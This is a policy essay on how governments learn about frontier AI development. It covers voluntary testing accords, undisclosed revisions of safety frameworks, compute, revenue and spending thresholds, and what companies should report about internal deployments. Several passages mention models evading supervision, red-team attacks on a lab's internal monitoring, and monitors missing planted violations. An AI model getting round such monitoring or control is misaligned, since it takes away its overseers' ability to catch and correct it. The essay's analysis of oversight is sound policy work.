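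The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force agreed some with the six companies, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are due and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. How much the auditors can establish will depend on what the companies let them see.

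Microsoft is not among the six, although it has a testing agreement with the government and publishes a safety framework.

### What companies publish

Officials can also read what the companies publish, including their safety frameworks, but companies revise these documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of each revision a company discloses in its own account of the changes, such as a changelog or an announcement.

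Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven issued more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu tested whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction.

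For eight of the pairs there was an account to read. (The other four were all xAI's, which published none.) Those eight revisions made 392 material changes. The accounts failed to identify 118 of them at all, and for another 134 they pointed to the commitment or its general subject without giving the direction or substance of the change. That gives two rates of silence:

strict: (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

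lenient: 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

When companies had published an account, they were silent, by the strict measure, about 70 per cent of the commitments they weakened and 52 per cent of those they strengthened. For example, an early version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to keep enabling "external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

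Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments. When these are included, those 230 changes make up a little under half of all material changes.

The 30 per cent figure is more reliable than the 64 per cent figure. The coders often disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial, and the higher figure depends on that distinction. They agreed much better on whether the company had mentioned a change at all. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the rates fell from 64 and 30 per cent to 49 and 20 per cent.

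Anyone with both versions of a document can find a "silent" change by running them through a text-comparison program. Anthropic publishes such a marked-up comparison for most of its revisions, though not for its largest. Officials have to be diligent about saving old versions, since companies replaced nine files with altered text under the same label or web address, but they don't need a statute to do so. The study is better evidence that companies describe their own conduct selectively than that governments cannot follow what they promise. Comparing texts cannot show whether companies keep those promises.

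It also gives supporters of legislation a reason for caution. California's SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law did, but they give no sign that it made the accounts more complete. Zhu's explanation is that a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing the changes, and he proposes requiring the list.

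A government would want to read more than frameworks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on a much wider range of disclosures about their models. According to Zhu, the index shows that transparency improved at first but has since declined.

### The case for relying on cooperation

Governments can set up voluntary arrangements quickly. Officials designed the June framework in two months, whereas the Biden administration took more than ten months to get from an executive order to a proposed rule, even though it could use an existing statute. Congress has still not passed a reporting law. Because the most capable model changes every few weeks, an imperfect arrangement this year may be more useful than a good law three years from now.

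Companies may also be more candid with officials who cannot fine them. The best evidence is the cryptography case, in which Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about dangerous findings that no law required them to report. One benefit companies get in return, according to the Congressional Research Service, is closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies. A company may value this more once its own models start finding weaknesses in the software it relies on.

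Flexibility is the strongest point, because the NSA can change its benchmark as soon as a new ability appears. It also tests what a model can do directly, while training compute is only a proxy for this. De Mooy notes that developers can structure their training to stay below a compute threshold, and that later training can add abilities with very little compute. Under the 2024 rule, the department could have updated its thresholds only through a formal process.

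These advantages depend on goodwill that either side can withdraw. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day in office, and OpenAI weakened its own promise of government access in a routine revision. A company can also be open about mathematics while saying little about a failed safeguard. Nobody in government would know that anything was missing, because no voluntary arrangement specifies what a complete disclosure should contain.

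Companies can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do so, and a developer with poor safeguards has the most to lose by letting the NSA in. The gap among makers of closed models looks small for now, because there are only about five frontier labs and the best known all cooperate. But a new company that reaches the frontier does not have to tell anyone, and the June framework does not cover developers of open-weight models, however capable their models become.

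## Which companies should have to report?

The reporting laws and bills of the past two years mostly target a handful of companies. When the FRONTIER bill appeared in July 2026, one of its Republican sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, praised it for covering only the developers of the most powerful models and leaving start-ups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

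The case for such a narrow law starts with the cost of training. On the chips in the earlier example, a training run of 10^26 operations needs

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), the run costs about $140 million, before the developer has paid for staff, data or failed experiments. Few organisations can spend that much on one model.

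Reporting will add little to the costs of companies that can afford a frontier training run. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that it would take 330 hours a year. At $150 an hour, that is about $50,000, or 0.04 per cent of the cost of such a run. A small team training a model with 6 × 10^23 operations would spend about $830,000 on chips, and the same paperwork would add 6 per cent to that.

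Officials' time is limited too. If fifteen companies reported every quarter, a small office could read all 60 reports a year closely and ask questions about them. It could not do that if every company that trains a model had to report.

All of this assumes that the most dangerous models come from the companies that spend the most. How much a law relies on that assumption depends on what its threshold measures.

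### What a threshold can measure

Training compute is the usual criterion, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so a law can require notice of a model before it exists. Bommasani and colleagues add that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and that the data centre's operator may be able to check the figure.

Training compute is a poor guide to some kinds of danger. Models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, so Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. And two models with the same training compute pose different risks if one has a hundred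 million users and the other has none.

A revenue threshold is easy to check against a company's accounts, and it exempts start-ups. But it also exempts well-funded companies that have no sales. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 without having a product. The threshold might also cover a carmaker with huge revenues that is only trying out a modest model. Bommasani and colleagues warn against "customary developer-level metrics" such as staff numbers for both reasons, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by some of them.

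Spending on AI development is a better guide to which companies the law is meant to cover, since a laboratory without customers still has to pay for chips and researchers. But the accounting is difficult, because someone has to decide whether a carmaker's self-driving software counts, and how to divide the cost of a data centre that trains models at night and serves customers by day. A spending threshold also favours efficient developers, who may build a comparable model for much less.

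Tested capability is the most direct measure. If the worry is that models can break into computer networks, a law can cover the models that do well on a hacking test, which is how the NSA decides which models fall under the June 2026 framework. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure. Everyone accepts the test for lead, but Bommasani and colleagues say it is still unclear which AI evaluations are trustworthy enough. Tests of a model's capability also give results only after training, too late for a law that requires notice of plans. And if developers run the tests themselves, the careless ones may never discover that they have crossed the threshold.

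That last problem affects any threshold that companies apply to themselves. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, but employers decide for themselves whether their software counts. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. An outsider could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or were not covered by it. A frontier reporting law would apply to far fewer companies, and most of them are famous, so officials would notice if Google filed nothing. They would be much less likely to notice if a little-known laboratory with a billion dollars did the same.

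### The thresholds in law and in Congress

American state legislators have settled on a combination of compute and revenue. California's SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

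The European Union relies on compute and sets its thresholds much lower. European Commission guidelines treat a model as "general-purpose" at roughly 10^23 operations if it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Above 10^25, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission, test the model for severe risks and reduce them. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its reach, such as having 10,000 registered business users.

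South Korea's decree under the AI Basic Act uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights.

The thresholds proposed in Congress have changed quickly. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER bill and defined large frontier developers by revenue above $500 million. The bill introduced in July 2026 replaced that test with three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The lowest tier depends only on compute, while the upper two combine revenue with development spending over the previous 36 months, including spending by affiliated companies.

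Trahan has since revised the bill. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she says the new version would place independent evaluators inside "the largest AI labs". It therefore still treats companies differently by size, but she does not say where the boundaries now lie, so the table gives the July tiers, which the revision may have changed.

| Rule | Who has to do something | Who has to do more |
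|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, from roughly 10^23 FLOP | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates |
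| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of systems at or above 10^26 FLOP that meet further conditions | No second tier |
| FRONTIER bill, July 2026 version | Developers of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in development spending. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

Companies may eventually have to follow several of these at once. The July bill would have overridden the three state laws, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the federal bills now under discussion would override stronger state laws.

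### Four developers under the same rules

Imagine four developers that all offer their models in every one of these places:

- A rich laboratory has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It earns $8 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI development in three years.
- A start-up has trained a model with the same compute. It has spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money and earns nothing.
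- An open-weight developer has trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It earns $2 billion a year and has spent $3 billion.
- A small team has trained a model with 6 × 10^23 operations and has little money of any kind.

| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | EU | South Korea | FRONTIER bill, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory | All duties | Systemic-risk duties | Covered if the further conditions apply | Very large tier |
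| Start-up | Lighter duties only | Systemic-risk duties | Covered if the further conditions apply | Lowest tier only |
| Open-weight developer | Not covered | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small team | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |

A start-up's model might be as dangerous as a rich laboratory's, but the start-up has far fewer legal obligations in the United States. In California, it must publish a short report when it releases a model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If it never released the model, the state might hear nothing from the company unless a serious incident occurred.

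The July bill almost closed this gap. A start-up that has spent $1.5 billion easily passes the spending test for the large tier. But the tier also requires revenue above $50 million, so a start-up earning less stays in the lowest tier, where it needs no framework, annual audit or entry in the federal register of developers. Requiring either test instead of both would bring it in. That change would also bring in some companies with substantial revenue and modest AI spending, but only if they had trained a model above 10^26 operations, and there can't be many of those.

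No American rule covers the open-weight developer, despite its $2 billion in revenue, because it falls below the compute threshold they all share. In Europe it has the full set of duties, because the AI Act's concessions for open models do not extend to those with systemic risk. The EU's lower threshold matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw the weights once people have copied them.

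Only the EU requires anything of the small team. The team must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documents that the authorities can ask to see, unless it releases the model under a free licence. Officials would learn little about dangerous abilities from any of this.

The rules also differ on what happens when one company modifies another's model. The Commission's guidelines treat the second company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the open-weight model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about $17 million of chip time at the same assumed price. Someone who removes the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of extra training stays far below the threshold.

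### Should the law cover models or companies?

These oddities come partly from using facts about a model to decide which companies to regulate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes choosing companies by their own characteristics instead, with total spending on AI research and development as the leading candidate for a test. A company's duties would then apply to its conduct as a whole rather than to each model separately.

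One of their arguments is that compute was becoming a worse proxy, as developers got more of their models' ability from later training and from longer reasoning at the time of use. The other is that some risks aren't tied to a particular model. A thief who steals a laboratory's research methods may do as much harm as one who steals a model, and staff may use a series of experimental models that never become products. Rules that start with a particular model are poorly suited to these risks, whereas a duty to describe the company's security and internal deployment covers them however many models it has. Bommasani and colleagues also mention a precedent in banking law, under which the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, whatever products they sell.

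*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in the same month and seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It calls generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" and finds compute perhaps the most attractive measure of cost. LawAI, a legal think tank, had agreed in its comments on the draft that thresholds combining compute with other measures were preferable to those based on the developer.

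The report only weakly prefers compute, though. It says lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. For safety policy, it finds test results and a model's observed impact more promising, if the practical problems can be solved. Its default advice is to match the threshold to the law's purpose.

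Its case against developer-level thresholds also does little to weaken Ball and Ramakrishnan's position. Bommasani and colleagues object to measures such as staff numbers and total revenue, which ignore what is special about AI companies. Measuring spending on AI development avoids this objection. It would include a small laboratory with a large budget and exclude the carmaker unless it had become a serious AI developer.

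A spending test and a compute threshold work better together. A spending test is a good way to decide which companies should describe their security, internal use of models and plans. A compute threshold lets officials learn that a company nobody was watching has just begun an unusually large training run, which a spending test cannot reveal. The FRONTIER bill uses compute for its first tier and financial tests for the others, which is roughly the right design apart from the revenue condition.

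### How many models will cross the line?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because chips get cheaper and training runs get bigger. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning tried to estimate how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Their forecasts for the end of 2028, with 90 per cent confidence intervals, were

above 10^25 FLOP: 103 to 306 models

above 10^26 FLOP: 45 to 148 models

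They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise from one year to the next.

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had found just over 30 models above 10^25. Any count for December 2026 is a rougher estimate because the leading companies mostly keep their training compute secret, so it is hard to say whether the forecast is on course. This secrecy is also a reason to want companies to report the figures, since legislators are now choosing thresholds without knowing how many models lie on either side.

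These forecasts count models, not companies. Five laboratories that each trained ten models above 10^26 operations would together exceed the lower end of the 2028 range. A law that requires a report for every model could therefore produce many more reports without covering any new companies, while the number of reports under a law that requires one per company would hardly change. The forecasts are a stronger argument against per-model duties than against the threshold.

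Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep officials' workload manageable, but it would judge a model's danger by comparison with the largest run. If someone trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and the rich laboratory and the start-up above would no longer have to report, although their models would be as capable as before. Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might prefer to keep secret.

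LawAI argues that every threshold goes out of date and that lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update. The FRONTIER bill of July would let the official in charge raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if the worry is too many reports. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

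### Who escapes, and who benefits?

The best-known example of a developer that a narrow rule would miss is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its technical report on the V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual formula, that is

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it. Bommasani and colleagues cite the company as evidence that small organisations can develop hugely influential and possibly risky models.

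However, R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Under a law that covered only OpenAI, officials could have learned what such a model can do before DeepSeek matched it. Narrow rules can therefore provide early warning of new abilities without covering everyone who later acquires them. They would not provide that warning if a developer below the threshold was first to build a model with those abilities, and they can't show who has the abilities afterwards.

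The opposite complaint is that reporting rules protect the companies that already dominate. In October 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks attacked a draft safety bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, and Sacks predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the price assumed above, such a run costs about $14 million in chip time, which plenty of start-ups can raise. The forecast by Kumar and Manning supports at least the direction of his prediction.

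Rules can protect incumbents in several ways. A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. A start-up near the threshold may train a smaller model than it would like, or sell itself to a rival that already has a compliance department. Large companies also have the staff to help officials write the detailed standards, and will naturally suggest their existing practices. Because Anthropic wrote the draft, it is reasonable to suspect that the bill would protect incumbents, although it would bind Anthropic as well.

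Supporters have little evidence to counter this. Trahan points out that many of the world's top AI companies are still in California, where SB 53 has been in force since January. But eleven months is a short time, and a law could weaken start-ups without driving the top companies out of the state.

The better reply is that the burden depends on the duty. Even for a model trained with 10^25 operations, the $50,000 of paperwork is about 0.4 per cent of what the company spends on chips. An annual audit or a permanent outside evaluator might cost millions, and few firms may be qualified to do the work. The July bill applied the audit only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on development, and the evaluator only to those that had spent $10 billion. Sacks himself conceded that some of the Anthropic bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

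The present arrangements also affect large and small companies differently. A newcomer can look up a threshold in a statute, but it can read the White House's testing framework only if it takes part.

Lowering the compute threshold would let fewer developers avoid reporting but burden more start-ups, so no single figure can satisfy both sets of critics. The figure matters less if the basic reporting requirement is very light. A law could require a one-page notice from anyone who trains a model above 10^25 operations, saying who they are, how much compute they used and whether they plan to release the weights, and reserve audits and detailed reports for the companies that spend the most. That would reach the open-weight developer in the example with almost no burden. It would still miss DeepSeek's V3, even if DeepSeek were an American company, because V3 was trained with less compute than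 that.

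## What should companies report routinely?

Officials would learn from a one-page notice that a large model exists and who made it. A law could require the companies that spend the most to report regularly on almost anything, but they could easily supply more than a government office could read. A sensible rule is to require an item only if an official might act differently after reading it.

Kolt and colleagues sort the possible contents into three categories:

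- Development and deployment: training runs under way or planned, the data, techniques and computing behind them, and what people use the company's models for.
- Risks and harms: the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous abilities, and incidents.
- Mitigations: technical safeguards and internal procedures, including occasions when a procedure failed or the company had not adopted it.

Their appendices show how long such a report could get. For cybersecurity alone, a developer would list its cloud providers, the locations of the data centres it trains in, and the known flaws in the software it uses. They raise two options for the deadline, a number of days before release or the moment a model reaches some level of ability, but do not choose between them. Timing matters as much as content, because a report that arrives after release can't help anyone prepare for the release.

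### Plans, tests, safeguards and security

Notice of a planned training run lets a government book its testers, find specialists with security clearance, and check the company's defences before there is a model to steal. For the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, notice on the first day of training would have come about 65 days before training finished. Giving notice takes the developer almost no staff time, since it already knows the budget and start date. The commercial risk is a bigger concern, because a rival that learned of the run could time its own release to match. Companies should give notice before the run starts and correct it if their plans change.

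Test results help an official decide whether to repeat the tests, warn the people who would have to defend against the model, or take no action. A score alone is not much use for this, because the official also needs to know which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, and how a human expert does on the same task. Frontier developers mostly run such tests anyway, so writing them up takes little extra work, although having to disclose the results may discourage testing. Companies should report the results before they release the model or use it widely in-house, whichever comes first.

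Companies should describe their safeguards alongside their test results. Officials can then judge whether ordinary users could reach a dangerous ability and whether to press the company for a fix. However, a precise description of a filter can help people get around it. Companies should also report promptly when they remove or weaken a safeguard, which may happen months after release.

Companies should also report how well they can protect a model's weights from theft. If a company cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service, its government may want to help protect the model, or plan on the assumption that an adversary will soon have it too. The company should name the kinds of attacker it expects to stop, and submit this report before training ends. Of all the items reported, this one would do the most harm if it leaked, because it could help attackers steal the weights.

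### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois impose nearly the same routine duties on large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, calls the result a de facto national standard. All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

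The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers much of the same ground in more detail.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published; ten topics; yearly review | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics, from January 2028 | Unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office; assessment at least yearly |
| Release report | Published by release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
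| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Part of the Model Report, which companies update at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Company details | None | Owners and contacts, every two years | Owners and contacts, every year | None |

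The ten framework topics include how a company decides that a model is dangerous, secures unreleased weights, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around its supervision. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the company chooses its own standards and methods but must then follow them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays only the framework and a yearly outside audit until 2028, so the release reports and quarterly summaries it requires should start in January 2027.

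The release reports that states require are thin. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. The list of languages seems unlikely to inform any safety decision. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part.

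The Model Report in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is much fuller. It has to include all test results relevant to the severe risks, an explanation of how the testers got and scored them, and a justification for treating the risks as acceptable. The company must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples are harder to polish than a summary, though five is a small number. If something is wrong in a tenth of the transcripts, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is

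1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

The AI Office can ask for more. Five are still enough for an official to see what kind of test it was.

The Code is also the only one of the four that requires companies to report plans and forecasts. In a Model Report, a company must describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. In its framework, it must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. None of the three state laws requires notice of a planned training run.

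In America and Europe, companies file release reports when they offer a model to others. The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the staff use triggers no release report. For such a model, officials in the three states depend on the required quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The laws do not list what the summary must contain. A company that made only a cursory assessment would have little to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses those risks.

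### Models that only the staff use

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing list in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They focus on models that do "privileged" work: AI research, writing training data, testing other models, or maintaining the systems the company uses to build and run its models. They include models that customers can also use, because these may have far more access and freedom inside the company than outside it.

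Their first category is capabilities. A company would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few standard tests, whether they are suddenly much better at something like hacking, and what share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones. Officials could then see a jump in ability before the public does. But a rival that learned of a large shift of computing towards internal research might speed up its own work, so Charnock and colleagues would publish a rounded summary or send the figure only to regulators. Frequent testing is also a burden, and the two tests they suggest, RE-Bench for AI research tasks and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, may soon be too easy for the best models.

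For usage, the company would list the tasks its models do, how long they typically work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These answers indicate how far an accident could spread. A faulty model that writes a few web pages does limited damage, but one that writes its successor's training data may pass the fault on. Reporting this could embarrass the company and reveal to competitors how it works. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot fully prevent the embarrassment, because the regulator might still dislike what it reads. Letting the regulator find such things is much of the reason for having the report, even though it is a drawback for the company.

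Under safety mitigations, a company would describe its monitoring and its own attempts to defeat that monitoring. Such attempts can reveal weaknesses, as when David Rein of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a model trying to escape supervision. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour, which is fairly safe to describe, from detectors that catch particular violations.

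Governance covers which uses a company forbids, who has access to its models, and what it does when a model behaves worryingly. Anthropic, for example, tested Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in a 24-hour window before deploying it widely inside the company. Such facts help an official judge whether a few insiders could misuse a powerful model. As with test results, having to publish failings may discourage a company from looking for them. A company may also cite a competitor's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own.

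For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four questions with high value and low risk:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

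Only the last question has a numerical answer. A company could answer the other three with the same paragraphs every quarter, and an official would struggle to tell whether anything had changed. It would help if companies also reported how long their models work unsupervised, which should reveal little to rivals.

A quarterly schedule is easy to enforce but slow. Suppose that a model spends six weeks in internal use, the least that Mythos Preview did, starting at a random point in a 13-week quarter. The chance that a filing date falls within those weeks is only

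6 / 13 ≈ 46%.

If companies reported only on a fixed schedule, officials would usually learn of a new model from its announcement. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a single report format for California, New York and the EU. They recommend that a company write a report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the deployment is safe. The report can usually be kept short by concentrating on the most capable or riskiest internal model.

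An event trigger is weak because the company decides what counts as "substantially". Charnock and colleagues combine the trigger with a fixed schedule, so that a company reports after any significant change and at least every 90 days. They also like the idea of matching a report's depth to how much the risk has changed, so that a company could mostly reaffirm its last report if little changed that quarter. They don't estimate the cost, but expect most of it to come at the start, when the company has to compile an inventory of its internal models.

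### How much of the research is AI doing?

If AI systems take over AI research, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can write rules for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, would therefore have companies file a special set of confidential reports on this automation. The blueprint adds that people oversee less of the work as automation grows, and that nobody knows whether automated research will accelerate without limit or stall. Evidence on that question is accumulating inside the companies.

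The timing of the reports is modeled on American securities law. A developer would report on the automation of its research every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would give priority to measures that an outsider can audit, such as the share of computing used by autonomous AI work. The company's own estimates, such as how many hours of human research its models replaced, would only supplement these measures. Each report would also state how much of the AI's output people check. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

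Anthropic's published figures show why the choice of measure matters. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In a post that September, it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Charnock and colleagues note that in the spring, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average.

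An official could draw very different conclusions from these. The 90 per cent figure suggests that people have nearly dropped out, but writing code is only part of research, and engineers may still decide what to build and check the result. The 26 per cent figure suggests a smaller change. If people did the other 74 per cent at their old pace, and the work Claude led took none of their time, then total output would be

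1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times what they would have produced alone. That is a long way from four. The true gain could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, since supervising it takes time.

The 26 per cent figure also depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models and on a judgement about what counts as "leading" a piece of work. A different rater or definition might give 15 per cent or 40. The rise since February is more informative than the level, if the method stayed the same. If it did, a safety framework that the company reviews once a year could be badly out of date by the next review. The code figure is a poor guide to further change because it is already close to its maximum.

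Neither figure tells an official whether anyone is checking the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have companies report what share of the AI's output people examine, and would count oversight as meaningful only if reviewers have the time and information to do it properly. Suppose 20 reviewers work eight hours a day and the models propose 1,000 changes. Each change gets

20 × 480 / 1,000 = 9.6 minutes.

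At 5,000 changes it gets less than two. In both cases the company could truthfully say that a person reviewed everything, so it should report the number of changes and reviewers as well as the percentage reviewed. The share of computing is also a flawed measure, since a company can use a lot of computing on AI-run experiments that lead nowhere, but an auditor can check the logs.

### Will anyone learn anything from a form?

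Critics of fixed forms can point to California's list of languages and contact details. They argue that companies will fill in every box and have lawyers remove anything interesting, while officials check that the boxes are full. The form will also be out of date. One written in 2025 would have had sections on biology and hacking, but probably none on mathematics, where OpenAI's "step change" came. Companies may also treat a legal list of disclosures as the most they ever need to say, a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal.

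This is a good argument against a form with only boxes to fill in. But without any fixed questions, each company will choose the measures that flatter it and replace them when they no longer do. Anthropic's three figures are interesting, yet nobody could use them to compare Anthropic with Google. Officials need a few numbers defined the same way every quarter, mainly so they can notice when one changes.

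Open questions can bring out information that numerical reporting misses. Asking how internal models differ from public ones, for example, would have covered the jump in mathematics. The EU Code requires companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. That is harder to answer vaguely than a question about their commitment to safety, and officials can hold companies to the answer later. The questions also need to change over time, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements without a new statute.

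Here is what a one-page quarterly report might look like. Tarn Laboratories and its models are invented.

| Tarn Laboratories, report for January to March 2027 | This quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs finished | Tarn 5, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on 9 February | None |
| Training runs planned | Tarn 6, 9 × 10^26 FLOP, from June | Tarn 6, no date |
| Break-ins to our test company network, safeguards off | Tarn 5: 7 of 20 attempts | Tarn 4 (public): 0 of 20 |
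| Other new abilities | Much better at designing its own experiments | None |
| Tests not done | Chemical weapons; no specialist available until May | None |
| Planted violations our monitor missed | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Attackers our security should stop | Criminal groups; probably not a state intelligence service | Same |
| Staff using our best internal model | 1,900, for coding, research and writing tests | 1,750, same tasks |
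| Typical time a model works unsupervised | 9 hours | 2 hours |
| Research computing used by autonomous AI | 31% | 18% |
| Changes to training code written by AI | 92% of 40,000 | 90% of 22,000 |
| Changes to training code that a person read first | 35% | 70% |
| Why we think internal use is safe | The monitor catches most violations, and models cannot copy their own weights | Same |
| What would change our mind | A model evading the monitor outside a test | Same |
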